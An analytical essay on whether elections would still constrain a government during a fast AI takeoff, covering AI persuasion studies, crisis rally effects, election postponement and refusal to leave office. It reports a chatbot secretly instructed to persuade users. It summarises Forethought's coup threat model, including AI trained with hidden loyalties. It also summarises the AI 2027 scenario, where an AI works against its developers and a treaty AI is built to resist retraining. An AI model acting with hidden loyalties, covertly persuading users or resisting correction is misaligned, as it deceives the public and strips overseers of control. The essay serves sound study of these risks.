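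Hackenburg and another team (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments on what makes AI models persuasive, in which 76,977 people discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Model size and the use of personal data mattered less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that the most important factor was how many facts the model put into its answers. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

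If personal data adds little to persuasion, a government gains less than one might expect from knowing a lot about its citizens. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages and conversations with AI were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. The evidence is mixed, because Matz and colleagues found that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile worked better.

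*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the best human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

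The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI to 4.1 points.

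Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

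### Why the effect shrinks outside experiments

The participants in these experiments had agreed to read political arguments, often for pay. Most voters would close the chat or never open it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning at both reaching voters and persuading them. It estimates that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, but that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily.

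Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota took part. After four weeks in which people got used to the chatbot, the researchers divided them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group used an ordinary version of the chatbot.
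- Another used a version with secret instructions to argue against the person's views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The last group used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. Even so, the secret instructions moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, these would have been shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

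One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case. It raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who did see the arguments still changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a long, detailed discussion.

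Another test fell between these extremes. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. A government that could get people to discuss its record with a chatbot shortly before an election might therefore change opinion much more than one that inserted its message into conversations about other topics.

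Users also noticed the secret persuasion. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more effect but would probably drive more users away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a similar problem for campaigns, which the public judges more harshly both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

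Persuasion is also harder in real campaigns, where voters hear from both sides and many have supported the same party for years. Velez and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, which found that contact from campaigns had minimal effects on voters' choices in general elections. They expect secret persuasion to work even less well on a divisive issue or in a high-profile election. Super PACs that supported faster AI development also had trouble in the 2026 midterms, where they spent large sums but won few victories.

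Small effects can still decide a close election. If half the electorate used a chatbot that moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than that each in 2016. The experiment also used a restrained chatbot that nobody had specially trained to persuade, so a determined government might sway more voters.

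### If only one side has the strongest model

A government could use a powerful model to run its campaign as well as to hide or promote particular policies. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful AI could decide contests that now depend on people's skill and effort. The opposition might have only public models, especially if companies kept their best ones private.

Public models could still be good enough to compete. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, with Claude models the strongest and Grok the weakest. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did, so an opposition party with a slightly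 older model could make up some of the difference by adapting it well.

The number of people each side reaches may matter more than the quality of its model. The invented example in the table multiplies the effect of a persuasive conversation by the share of voters who have one, assuming that the effects add up and last until the vote.

| Situation | Government's effect | Opposition's effect | Government's net gain |
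|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models and equal reach | 10 points × 10% = 1 | 10 points × 10% = 1 | 0 points |
| Government has a better model | 15 points × 10% = 1.5 | 10 points × 10% = 1 | 0.5 points |
| Government reaches more people | 10 points × 40% = 4 | 10 points × 10% = 1 | 3 points |
| Government has both advantages | 15 points × 40% = 6 | 10 points × 10% = 1 | 5 points |

In this example, making the model 50% more persuasive gains the government half a point, while reaching four times as many people gains it three points. A government could get this reach by putting a persuasive assistant into public services that people must use, such as tax or benefits websites. It could also press companies to change the chatbots people already use. Both would be easier to detect than a better campaign message, because journalists and opposition parties could use the same services and record the answers.

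These numbers may not hold if future models persuade people differently from current ones. Nobody has tested a model far beyond human ability. The experiments suggest that much of AI's advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly, and there is a limit to how much people can read. But a far more capable system might find other ways to persuade people, or be so useful that they talk to it for hours every day and trust its judgement on politics. A government with sole access to such a system could gain much more than the table shows.

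If the opposition had an equally good model and could reach as many people, much of the persuasion would cancel out. The opposition could also use its model to check the government's claims, search public records and explain complicated decisions to voters. But competition could make the debate less truthful if both sides trained their models to be as persuasive as possible and accuracy fell as it did in the 2025 experiments.

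An equal model would do less to help the opposition uncover secrets. It might detect unusual spending or electricity use, much as rumours about land and housing led Engel to the Manhattan Project. But it could not read classified files, and Engel knew something was going on long before he could find out what.

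## Would a security emergency strengthen the government or postpone the vote?

A fast takeoff could bring several kinds of emergency. Criminals or a hostile state could use AI to attack banks, hospitals or power grids, perhaps through encryption weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. A rival state that feared being left behind could threaten the leading AI project's data centres. An AI system could escape its developers' control. A government could also call the race to build better AI an emergency in itself. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, which lets it call any slowdown dangerous.

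An emergency could weaken electoral control by making the government more popular, whatever it had done with AI, or by giving it a reason to put off the vote.

### How much support a crisis brings

The rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for the government during a war, attack or other crisis. The political scientist John Mueller introduced the idea in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He required the event to be international, to involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and to be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

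*Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) lists dramatic technological developments, such as the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, among the events that Mueller thought could rally the public behind a president. Mueller found that the public reacted to good and bad news in about the same way, by approving more of the president. Richard Brody later studied a longer period and found that more than three-quarters of 45 sudden military interventions, major diplomatic actions and technological developments led to higher approval. Summits with the Soviet Union and new developments in existing wars lowered approval as often as they raised it.

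The largest rally on record followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose from 51% on 10 September to 86% five days later and 90% on 22 September. Most of the new support came from people who had not liked him. Between August and late September, approval rose from 28% to 84% among Democrats, but only from 89% to 98% among Republicans, whose approval could not rise much further.

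Covid-19 produced a much smaller rally in the United States. Gallup put Donald Trump's approval at 44% in early March 2020 and 49% later that month. By early June it had fallen to 39%, and he lost the election in November. In Germany, satisfaction with the federal government rose from 35% to 63% in a month, according to the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll. Chancellor Angela Merkel's party still had its worst result ever in September 2021, though Merkel was not standing again.

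Researchers disagree about why people rally. One explanation is patriotism, since the president symbolises the nation as well as leading the government. Brody thought opposition politicians mattered more. If they stay silent or offer support, journalists have little criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president is doing well. Hetherington and Nelson think patriotism better explains how rallies start, and that the opposition's silence helps explain how long they last. They point out that politicians often stay silent because the public has already rallied. When the Republican John Connally criticised President Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians took American hostages in 1979, the public reaction was so hostile that he reversed himself.

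The attacks also changed how people judged the government. In March 2001, 30% of Americans said they trusted it to do the right thing always or most of the time. Two weeks after the attacks, 64% did, but by July 2002 trust had fallen close to its old level. It may have fallen because people went back to judging the government on domestic issues. In a January 2002 poll, 69% trusted the government when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, but only 38% did when it mentioned the economy, health care and education. A government might therefore gain support for its AI policy by persuading people to think of AI as a security issue instead of a threat to their jobs.

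### When a crisis hurts the government

On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The conservative government, which had led in the polls, blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist extremists. Many voters connected the attack with the government's unpopular decision to send troops to Iraq, and the Socialists won the election.

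Studies based on post-election surveys had reached contradictory conclusions about the attack's effect, so Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, compared actual votes. Spaniards living abroad had already voted by post when the bombs went off. Montalvo compared the change in their votes since earlier elections with the change among people who voted in Spain after the attack, and concluded that the bombings had a large effect on the result. This assumes that the two groups' votes would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison also can't show whether voters were punishing the government for Iraq, for blaming ETA or for failing to prevent the attack.

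The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, did not rally Americans behind Trump. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews the American polls. In The New York Times's average, Trump's approval was 41% just before the war and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. By mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level.

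Other polls differ on whether approval fell, but none shows a clear rise. RealClearPolling's *How Trump’s Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026) reports that its average fell from 43.5% to about 40.9% by early April. AP-NORC's *Trump’s overall approval rating is steady* (2026) puts approval at 36% in early February and 37% in June.

Ramsay and Gallagher found that most people had made up their minds almost immediately. In a poll from the second week, 59% said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons for attacking. Roughly 80% of Democrats and 60% of independents, the groups that had rallied most in 2001, withheld their support.

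Trump's party then lost heavily in the November midterms, but the war may not have been the main reason. Ramsay and Gallagher say that its effect on his approval can't be cleanly separated from the effects of tariffs and violence by immigration officers, which were also unpopular. Most voters in the CBS News exit polls said that inflation had caused them hardship, though the war contributed to inflation. L'Orient Today's *Trump's approval hits new 36 percent low as fuel prices surge* (2026) links a fall in his approval in late March to the war and the price of fuel.

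These cases suggest that a government gains most when an outsider attacks without warning and voters don't hold the government responsible. A foreign cyberattack that cut off electricity might fit. If an AI system escaped from a project the government directed, voters would have good reason to blame the government, as many did in Spain. A warning based on classified evidence might not convince people who already distrusted the president.

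### How long a rally lasts compared with a takeoff

The table shows presidential approval in four crises.

| Crisis | Before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 64% | 89% | Close to the pre-war level within eight months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 51% | 90% | 68% after 14 months |
| Covid-19, 2020 | 44% | 49% | 39% after three months |
| Iran war, 2026 | 41% | No rise | 36% after five and a half months |

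John F. Kennedy's rally after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 also faded within six to eight months. If a crisis began on a random date and the rally lasted seven months, the rally would have a 7/48 (15%) chance of including a presidential election and a 7/24 (29%) chance of including a congressional one. The extra support would usually be gone by the election. George H. W. Bush had 89% approval in early March 1991 and lost the election 20 months later.

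The rally after September 2001 lasted long enough to affect the midterms of November 2002. The president's party gained seats in both houses of Congress, which had not happened in a president's first term since 1934. The attacks had not made more people identify as Republicans, so Hetherington and Nelson give much of the credit to Bush's energetic campaigning. By making the election about himself, he helped his party benefit from his popularity.

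Several emergencies in a row might prolong a rally, but Brody's finding about developments in existing wars suggests that later events in the same crisis would raise support less reliably than the first.

A government that can choose the election date can time the vote to benefit from an emergency. In 2020 the premier of British Columbia, John Horgan, called an election a year early, during the pandemic, and turned his minority government into a majority. A prime minister could do the same a few weeks after an AI emergency, before people had worked out who was to blame. The government would then have a new term of up to five years, and the next election would probably come long after the takeoff.

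A rally could still affect what a government can do between elections. If it lasted six to eight months, it would cover most of a nine-month takeoff. Members of Congress who would normally oppose the president might keep quiet or vote for powers they would later regret granting. Three days after the attacks of 2001, both houses authorised military force against those responsible, with only one member voting against. Presidents of both parties still relied on that law twenty years later.

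### Who can postpone an election?

A US president has no power to postpone a federal election, even after declaring a national emergency. Federal law sets the date as the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, and Congress would have to pass a new law to change it. A 2022 law lets states extend voting for president after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, but only under rules they adopted before election day.

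A president could not legally stay in office by delaying the election, even with the help of Congress. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not anyone has voted. Without an elected successor, the speaker of the House would normally take over. But House members' terms end on 3 January, so there would be no speaker if their elections had been delayed too. The next in line is the president pro tempore of the Senate, where about two-thirds of the members would still have time left to serve. A president who wanted to stay longer would need a constitutional amendment or would have to refuse to leave.

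The United States has held elections on schedule even during its worst wars. In August 1864, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln thought he would probably lose reelection, but the vote went ahead in the states that had not seceded, and he won. Franklin Roosevelt ran for reelection in 1944 while millions of Americans were serving abroad.

Local elections have been easier to postpone. New York City was holding a mayoral primary on 11 September 2001. Officials stopped the vote and held it two weeks later. Mayor Rudy Giuliani, whose popularity had soared, then asked to stay in office for three months after his term ended. The state legislature did not pass the necessary law, and he left on time.

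In Britain, Parliament can postpone an election by passing an ordinary law. The Parliament elected in November 1935 had a maximum term of five years, but it extended that term by a year five times between 1940 and 1944, and the next election took place in July 1945. All the main parties had joined the wartime government, so the delay did not keep an opposition out of power. The House of Lords also had to agree, because it keeps a full veto over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. Soon after Germany surrendered, the Labour Party refused to stay in the coalition for the rest of the war against Japan. Winston Churchill then called the election, which had been delayed by more than four years, and lost it by a landslide.

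In Ukraine, a war with no clear end has postponed elections. Martial law, in force since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, bans presidential, parliamentary and local elections. The constitution extends parliament's authority until martial law ends, as *Ukraine says it's preparing for elections, referendum. Is it realistic?* explains. Without the war, Ukrainians would have elected a parliament in October 2023 and a president in March 2024.

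Ukraine's parliament has to renew martial law, usually every 90 days, on a proposal from President Volodymyr Zelensky. It did so for the 21st time on 26 October 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Верховная рада в 21-й раз продлила военное положение в Украине* (2026). Центр журналистских расследований's *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней* (2026) reports that the latest extension runs until 29 January 2027 and passed with 293 votes. That is well above the 226 it needed.

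The reasons for postponing a wartime vote are strong. *About nine million abroad, millions under occupation, soldiers at the front* (Zoria, 2026) lists the people who could not easily vote in the wartime election that Trump wants Ukraine to hold. A working group of Ukraine's parliament (Verkhovna Rada, 2026) agreed that elections under martial law are impossible. In August, *Zelensky rejects wartime elections, says would 'split' Ukraine* (New Vision, 2026) reported that most of the public still supported suspending elections.

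Pressure for a vote has still grown. *Zelenskyy Faces Pressure to Hold Elections. What Stands in the Way?* (Schneid, 2026) describes a former defence minister's call for a wartime election. Zelensky rejected it, but by October he was ready to run in one, according to China Daily's *Zelensky says ready to run in wartime elections* (2026). NV's *Ukraine weighs online voting for frontline troops and occupied areas* (2026) reports that in November he suggested soldiers and people under occupation might vote online.

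Peace would not bring an immediate election either. The working group wants the campaign to start at least six months after a ceasefire and a new election law, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine defies Trump, rules out presidential elections in 2026* (2026). A fast AI takeoff could take less time than that.

### Elections during Covid-19

International IDEA's *Global Overview of COVID-19 Impact on Elections* (2020) covers February 2020 to February 2022. In that period, at least 80 countries and territories postponed a national or local election because of the pandemic, and at least 42 of them postponed a national one. At least 160 held elections despite the virus, and at least 65 held votes that they had earlier postponed. A country can appear in more than one count.

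The dates below come from International IDEA.

| Election | Planned | Held | Delay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, general | 19 September 2020 | 17 October 2020 | 4 weeks | Prime minister |
| Sri Lanka, parliamentary | 25 April 2020 | 5 August 2020 | 3 months | Election commission |
| Ethiopia, parliamentary | 29 August 2020 | 21 June 2021 | 10 months | Election board and parliament |
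| England, local | May 2020 | May 2021 | 12 months | Parliament |
| Hong Kong, legislative | 6 September 2020 | 19 December 2021 | 15 months | Chief executive, with emergency powers |

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, could choose the election date but had little room to delay it. The law limits a parliament to three years, and changing that limit takes a referendum or the votes of three-quarters of its members.

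In Hong Kong, which was not a democracy, China used the delay to cut the number of directly elected seats and to require every candidate to pass a loyalty test. Ethiopia's delay contributed to a conflict. The Tigray region rejected the delay and held its own election in September 2020, and a civil war began there two months later.

Most of these postponements were temporary, though. Officials could reduce the risk of infection at polling stations with postal votes, longer opening hours and masks. Once some countries had shown that they could vote safely, others found it harder to justify waiting.

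### Do emergencies lead to democratic decline?

A government can also use an emergency to weaken its opponents and then hold the election on time. States of emergency often let leaders detain people, ban protests or rule by decree.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. If the risk in a normal year were 4%, for example, it would be 7% in a year with an emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the exact figure depends on the method of analysis.

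The link doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and a violent conflict could lead to both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Even at the higher figure, most democracies could survive an emergency intact if the normal risk was low.

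Turkey declared an emergency after an attempted coup in July 2016 and kept it for two years. During that time the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and closed many news outlets. It won a referendum that gave the president much greater powers, and then brought the next election forward by more than a year, to June 2018. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won while the emergency was still in force. Turkey's voters went to the polls more often than planned, but the opposition had less chance of winning.

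The United States has stronger courts and a more independent press than Turkey had. When Trump used emergency powers in 2019 to pay for a border wall, he met resistance, which Lührmann and Rooney described in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency* as a sign of a more robust democracy. They still thought the declaration raised the risk of democratic decline. An AI emergency could involve broader powers. The Communications Act, for example, allows a president to take control of communications networks during a war or the threat of one. Using that law shortly before an election could make it much harder for the opposition to campaign.

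### How an AI emergency would differ

The case for postponing an election is strongest when people can't vote safely or can't vote at all. An AI emergency might create that problem by disabling voter registers, power supplies or the systems that report results. A two-week delay, like New York's in 2001, might then be long enough to switch to paper records. Online voting of the kind Zelensky suggested would be a poor solution if AI had found weaknesses in its encryption.

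Neither a race with another country nor an AI system that the government thought too dangerous to describe would stop people from reaching polling stations. The government's only argument for postponing the election would be that changing leaders at such a time was risky. Lincoln and Roosevelt could have made the same argument, but the wartime elections of 1864 and 1944 went ahead.

Voters would also find it harder to tell whether an AI emergency was real. Ukrainians can see the war, and people could follow the number of Covid-19 patients in hospital, but the evidence about an AI system might be classified tests that only the government and one company had seen. Opposition leaders could ask to examine it in private, but they might be unable to explain their conclusions to the public.

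An AI emergency might also have no clear end. Britain could vote after Germany surrendered, and in a pandemic governments could see infections falling. But knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI system would remain, and each new model could bring a new threat. A government that postponed elections until AI was safe could keep finding reasons to wait.

Legislatures usually limit emergencies by making governments ask for renewal, but the typical intervals between renewals are too long for a fast takeoff. Ukraine's 90-day interval would cover a third of a nine-month takeoff, and one of Britain's one-year extensions would cover all of it.

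Postponing the vote to a fixed date would weaken restraint less than postponing it indefinitely. In the starting example, with the vote 18 months away, a government expects to lose 21 by misbehaving. Moving the vote back a year would cut that to about 16, still enough to deter a government that stands to gain 15. If a fair vote also had only a 50% chance of ever taking place, the expected loss would fall to about 8.

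A government would need to postpone a vote only if one was due, and a nine-month takeoff has just a 19% chance of including a US presidential election. Emergency powers could matter in any takeoff, because a government could use them to take over an AI company, keep its decisions secret or restrict protests without changing the date of the next election.

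## What happens after the government loses the vote?

An election constrains a government only if the loser leaves office and the winner can change policy. A fast takeoff could give the losing side the means to stay in power, and it could leave the winning side with decisions that nobody can reverse.

### Why losers usually leave

No outside authority can force a national government to give up power. A defeated president commands the armed forces until the last day of the term, so it is a little surprising that defeated presidents leave. Political scientists call a democracy self-enforcing if the losers of an election leave office because leaving serves them better than refusing.

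In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski called democracy "a system in which parties lose elections". Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains why the losers accept defeat. Because the rules are predictable and the results are uncertain, they know there will be another election and that they might win it. They put up with a few years out of power because fighting could leave them much worse off.

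Suppose a governing party has just lost an election. Holding power is worth 100 to it, and it has a 40% chance of winning the next election, so leaving is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it refuses to leave, it has to hold out against courts, protesters and soldiers who disobey. Say it has an 80% chance of failing, and failure is worth −50 because its leaders would face prison or exile. Refusing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, which is less than 40, so the party leaves.

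Now suppose AI replaces many of the soldiers and officials who might disobey, so the chance of failure falls to 30%. Suppose also that control of the leading AI project raises the value of power to 200. Refusing to leave office is then worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 50 = 125. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to see which change matters more.

| Case | Chance that refusing fails | Value of power if refusing succeeds | Value of refusing | Value of leaving |
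|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defeat | 80% | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| More valuable power only | 80% | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| AI replaces people who might disobey | 30% | 100 | 55 | 40 |
| Both changes | 30% | 200 | 125 | 40 |
| More valuable power, and no hope of returning to office | 80% | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the people who might disobey is enough by itself to make this party refuse to leave, but a more valuable prize is not. With both changes, harsher punishment would do little to deter refusal. The penalty for failure would have to rise from 50 to more than 333 before leaving became the better choice, because the party would seldom face it. In the last row, the party expects the winners to entrench themselves, so it has nothing to gain by leaving, even though refusing would probably fail.

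James Fearon turned Przeworski's argument into a formula in the 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. Let p be a party's chance of winning each election, q its chance of seizing power permanently by force, and a the share of the country's wealth that the fighting would destroy. Both parties accept elections if

(1 − a) × q ≤ p ≤ (1 − a) × q + a

If the two sides are equally strong (q = 0.5) and fighting would destroy 30% of the wealth, neither side gains by fighting as long as the governing party's chance of winning an election is between 35% and 65%. AI could change both the balance of strength and the damage from fighting. A government with an automated army might have a 90% chance of winning by force. If AI also kept offices and factories running through strikes, fighting might destroy only 10% of the wealth. The range would then be 81% to 91%, and a governing party that expected to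 win only half of all elections would do better by fighting.

Fearon thought this account left out the main point of elections, because two parties that only wanted to take turns could toss a coin. In his explanation, each citizen knows how they are doing, but not whether others are angry enough to act. Someone who protests alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. An election gives everyone the same signal at the same time. If the government cancels the vote, or loses and stays, every citizen knows that every other citizen has seen it. Fearon's published version (2011) describes the electoral calendar as a way to coordinate rebellion, and the threat of rebellion is usually enough to make the loser leave.

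The threat of protest works only if enough protesters can remove a ruler. AI could raise the number needed. If that number exceeded the whole population, people would still know who had won the election, but they could no longer enforce the result by protesting.

*Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (Przeworski, 1999) argues that when people are roughly equal in strength, an election shows the losing side who would probably win a fight. It stops doing so once war becomes professional and technical. This happened long before AI, and any modern army could defeat an unarmed majority, yet governments in rich democracies kept leaving office when they lost elections. Part of the reason is that soldiers are citizens too, and may not fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Tanks and aircraft didn't remove this check because people still had to operate them, but an army that needed no soldiers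 would.

### How often losers have refused

Przeworski reported in 1999 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices, Argentina's level in 1976. In *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), he explained that in developed countries too much is at stake in turning against democracy. A takeoff that made a country richer might therefore protect its elections. But leaders in all those countries needed other people to keep them in power, so we can't tell from the historical record what they would have done without that need.

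Whether a leader gives up power after losing a vote can depend on whether other officials will help him keep it. In October 1988 Chile's military dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum on whether he should rule for eight more years. That night he asked the other commanders in his junta for emergency powers, and they refused. The head of the air force, Fernando Matthei, had already told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won. Pinochet gave up the presidency in March 1990.

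After losing the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump pressed state officials, the Justice Department and Vice President Mike Pence to help him change the result. Enough of them refused, and he left office on time. Good Authority warns that such attempts can do lasting damage even when they fail. If one party tries to overturn a result, the other may conclude that it will never win again once its opponents control the rules, and so become less willing to accept its own defeats.

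### How AI could help a defeated leader stay

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could seize power with AI far more capable than today's in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They identify three sources of danger:

- AI that openly obeys one person. A head of state might insist that military and government AI follow the orders of the person in charge, with only light legal checks.
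- AI with hidden loyalties. Someone inside an AI project, most likely a senior executive, could have systems trained to serve them secretly while appearing to serve everyone.
- Exclusive access. A few officials or executives could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion or cyber operations against opponents who have nothing as good.

A president who wanted military AI to be loyal to them would do best to seek that loyalty openly. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson pointed out that a company executive would have to hide a secret loyalty from testers for years, whereas a president could argue in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers and weapons do now. Davidson thinks such loyalty goes against the purpose of the US Constitution, which limits a president's control of the military, but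 he isn't confident that the wording forbids it.

A leader would not need the whole army to stay in power after losing the vote. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argued that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will, because few of them want to fight their own side. If a tenth of the forces obeyed the leader and the rest did nothing, that tenth might be enough.

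Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up" and wondered whether it should be higher, because either a president or a company could attempt one. The figure covers all AI-enabled coups, so the chance of one in which a government refuses to leave after losing an election must be lower. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post that takes the threat seriously, acknowledges that there has been little empirical work on it. Forethought's case is a chain of plausible steps, most of which nobody has been able to check against events.

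### Why refusing could still fail

The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, and better software can't replace them until factories have built the machines. The armed forces might therefore still be mostly human at the end of a nine-month takeoff. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, and that a war or the fear of one could lead to rushed deployment. Davidson thinks a company executive might never gain secret control of enough of an automated military, because he expects it to combine hundreds of different AI systems, some of them reviewed by suspicious contractors. This would be less of an obstacle for a president who demanded loyalty openly.

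Responsibility for American presidential elections is also divided among many officials and institutions. States and counties count the votes, and governors or other state officials certify them. The new Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January, and the defeated president's term ends automatically two weeks later. A defeated president who refused to leave office would face a successor whom the courts, the states and Congress had all recognised.

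None of these bodies could physically remove a president. Their decisions matter because soldiers, police officers, civil servants and banks use them to decide whom to obey. The public signal in Fearon's model works in much the same way. Whether the bodies' decisions would have the same effect on an automated force depends on how its developers designed it.

Many insiders would also have a lot to lose. Generals, ministers and executives who helped a leader stay in power could find that the leader no longer needed them, because AI could do their jobs too. Forethought argues that powerful people therefore have good reason to support safeguards while none of them knows who would end up in control. They have a motive to act early, because it might be too late to object once an AI system loyal to the leader was in place.

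AI could even make refusing to give up power harder than it is today. If military AI reliably rejected illegal orders, the chance of failure in the example might rise from 80% to 95%. Even with power worth 200, refusing would then be worth 0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 50 = −37.5. So the effect of automation depends mainly on whether the systems follow the law or the president when the two conflict.

An AI system would need some way to decide who is president after a disputed election, and that is hard to specify. In 2000, Americans waited five weeks until the Supreme Court ended the Florida recount by five votes to four. Davidson suggested that the system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. Human soldiers can change their minds when a constitutional crisis comes, but Davidson also warned that a government which automates its army and administration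 will have "implicitly baked in" answers to future crises, perhaps without noticing.

A defeated leader could also leave office but keep some power. Pinochet remained commander of Chile's army until 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency. An outgoing government might hand the leading AI project to a board of allies serving long, protected terms. The government would have obeyed the voters by leaving, but its successor would not control the country's most important institution.

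### The 2028 election in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a US presidential election in the middle of a takeoff. Its two endings split in October 2027. By then OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American AI company, has evidence that its best AI system is working against it, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

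In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people could still have taken control of their future. This ending doesn't mention the presidential election eleven months later. Politicians stay in office but almost always follow the AI's advice, so voters could have replaced all of them without changing much.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The president transfers most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain. A larger committee takes charge, with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The vice-president runs for president and trails badly in March 2028.

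The committee could use its AI to win the election for the vice-president, but it gives both parties equal access to it, partly on principle and partly because some members might otherwise tell the press. In July the United States and China agree to a treaty that ends their arms race, and the vice-president's support rises sharply. He leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

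This election is fairer than one might expect, but the voters know very little. In May the government releases a superhuman AI model with secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI. When voters ask the vice-president who controls the strongest systems, he mentions the committee without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to be in charge, but the vice-president says Congress would be too slow.

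The governing party wins the election in the scenario, so the scenario doesn't show whether it would have left office after losing. There is enough detail, though, to work out what the opponent could have changed by winning. A new president could have replaced the officials on the committee, who hold between a third and two-thirds of the seats. The executives would have stayed, and changes to the AI's basic instructions need the approval of the full committee.

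The treaty would have been even harder to change. Both countries agree to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, built to put enforcing the treaty first even if it is later retrained or given other orders. The replacement begins in August and takes several months. By the inauguration in January 2029, a president who wanted to withdraw might have had to fight the AI running on much of the country's own computing infrastructure. The outgoing government would have bound its successors less than four months before the vote.

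*AI 2027* is one story, and the events that rescue the vice-president are invented. It is useful here mainly because it shows that a country could hold an honest election on time after the most important choices had already been made.

### What a successor could undo

Decisions differ a lot in how easily a new government can reverse them. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Decision | What the successor could do | What would probably remain |
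|---|---|---|
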